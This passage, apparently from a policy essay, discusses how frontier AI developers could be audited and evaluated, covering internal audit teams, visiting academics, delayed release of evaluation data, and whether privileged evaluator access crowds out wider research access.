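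Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an auditor following an annual plan could miss two or three of them. They suggest checking different things at different intervals. They also favour a mixed team, in which a permanent chief auditor brings in outside specialists and can give each person only the sensitive information their task requires.

Internal auditors could be particularly good at finding problems with internal use because they are at the company all year, know its systems and don't have to negotiate for each document. But in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks at frontier developers covered the company's governance as a whole. The White House Accord may change that, since its signatories promised to form internal teams by the end of 2026.

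The public normally sees none of a company's internal audit work, and the auditors are still company employees. A board that wants rapid growth may also ignore them. Internal audit is therefore better as preparation for outside evaluation than as a replacement for it. An outside evaluator could repeat a sample of the auditors' checks and read the warnings the board received, which would take much less time than examining the company from scratch.

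### Mixed designs

Academics could join evaluation teams for a few months. METR has fewer than 30 technical staff, so even five visiting researchers would add noticeably to its capacity. They might bring expertise that the team lacks, and would return to their universities knowing which questions matter inside a company. But publishing afterwards could be difficult. A company might claim that a later paper on a similar subject drew on its secrets, and a young researcher who needs publications could lose a year's work. The contract would have to specify in advance which topics the researchers could still publish on.

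Universities could also recheck the evaluators' factual findings, as engineering colleges did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The academics would need access only to the material for each check, so this would put the company's secrets at less risk than a full assessment would.

Evaluators could also release their data after a delay. Much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report was sensitive because it could help competitors catch up. That reason weakens with time, since a method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in 18 months. Researchers could then test whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. Some material would have to stay secret for longer, including instructions for weapons and customers' conversations. An agreement could set a date for releasing everything else and require the company to justify each exception when that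 date arrives. The data would come too late to influence decisions about the evaluated model, but evaluators would know that other scientists would eventually read their work.

### Does privileged access crowd out broader access?

Critics of privileged access can argue that it makes wider access less likely. A company that has admitted METR can tell legislators that outsiders are already checking it. Supporting an embedded team also takes engineers' and lawyers' time that might otherwise go to improving a programme for academics. Evaluators and universities recruit from the same small group of specialists, and those who join evaluators may spend their time on findings they can't publish. Harrington and Vermeulen warned in 2024 that leaving outside research to any single organisation would create a bottleneck and narrow the range of expertise.

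Developers' past behaviour gives this argument some support. Early programmes for testing models before release mostly covered risks the companies had already prioritised, and imposed strict confidentiality. If embedded evaluation develops the same way, a problem that interests neither the company nor its chosen evaluators could go unstudied for years.

The opposite argument is that privileged access makes broader access cheaper and less frightening for companies. Somebody has to write the first contracts, build interfaces that show activations without exposing the weights, and find out which secrets need protecting. Once a company has done this for six evaluators, it can admit the next sixty researchers at a much lower cost per person. Evaluators can also publish facts for academics to analyse, such as the scores of unreleased Anthropic models in METR's November report.

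Neither argument has much direct evidence, because embedded assessments only began in March 2026. Developers had started to become less open before then, so privileged access can't have caused the original decline in openness, though it could make that decline easier to defend.

Companies could make crowding out less likely by tying evaluators' access to academics' access. For instance, a developer could promise to make any inspection tool it builds for an embedded evaluator available to vetted academics within six months, for use on models already on the market. The tool would exist anyway, and the academics would not need to see anything unreleased. If a developer refused even this, the critics' case would be much stronger.
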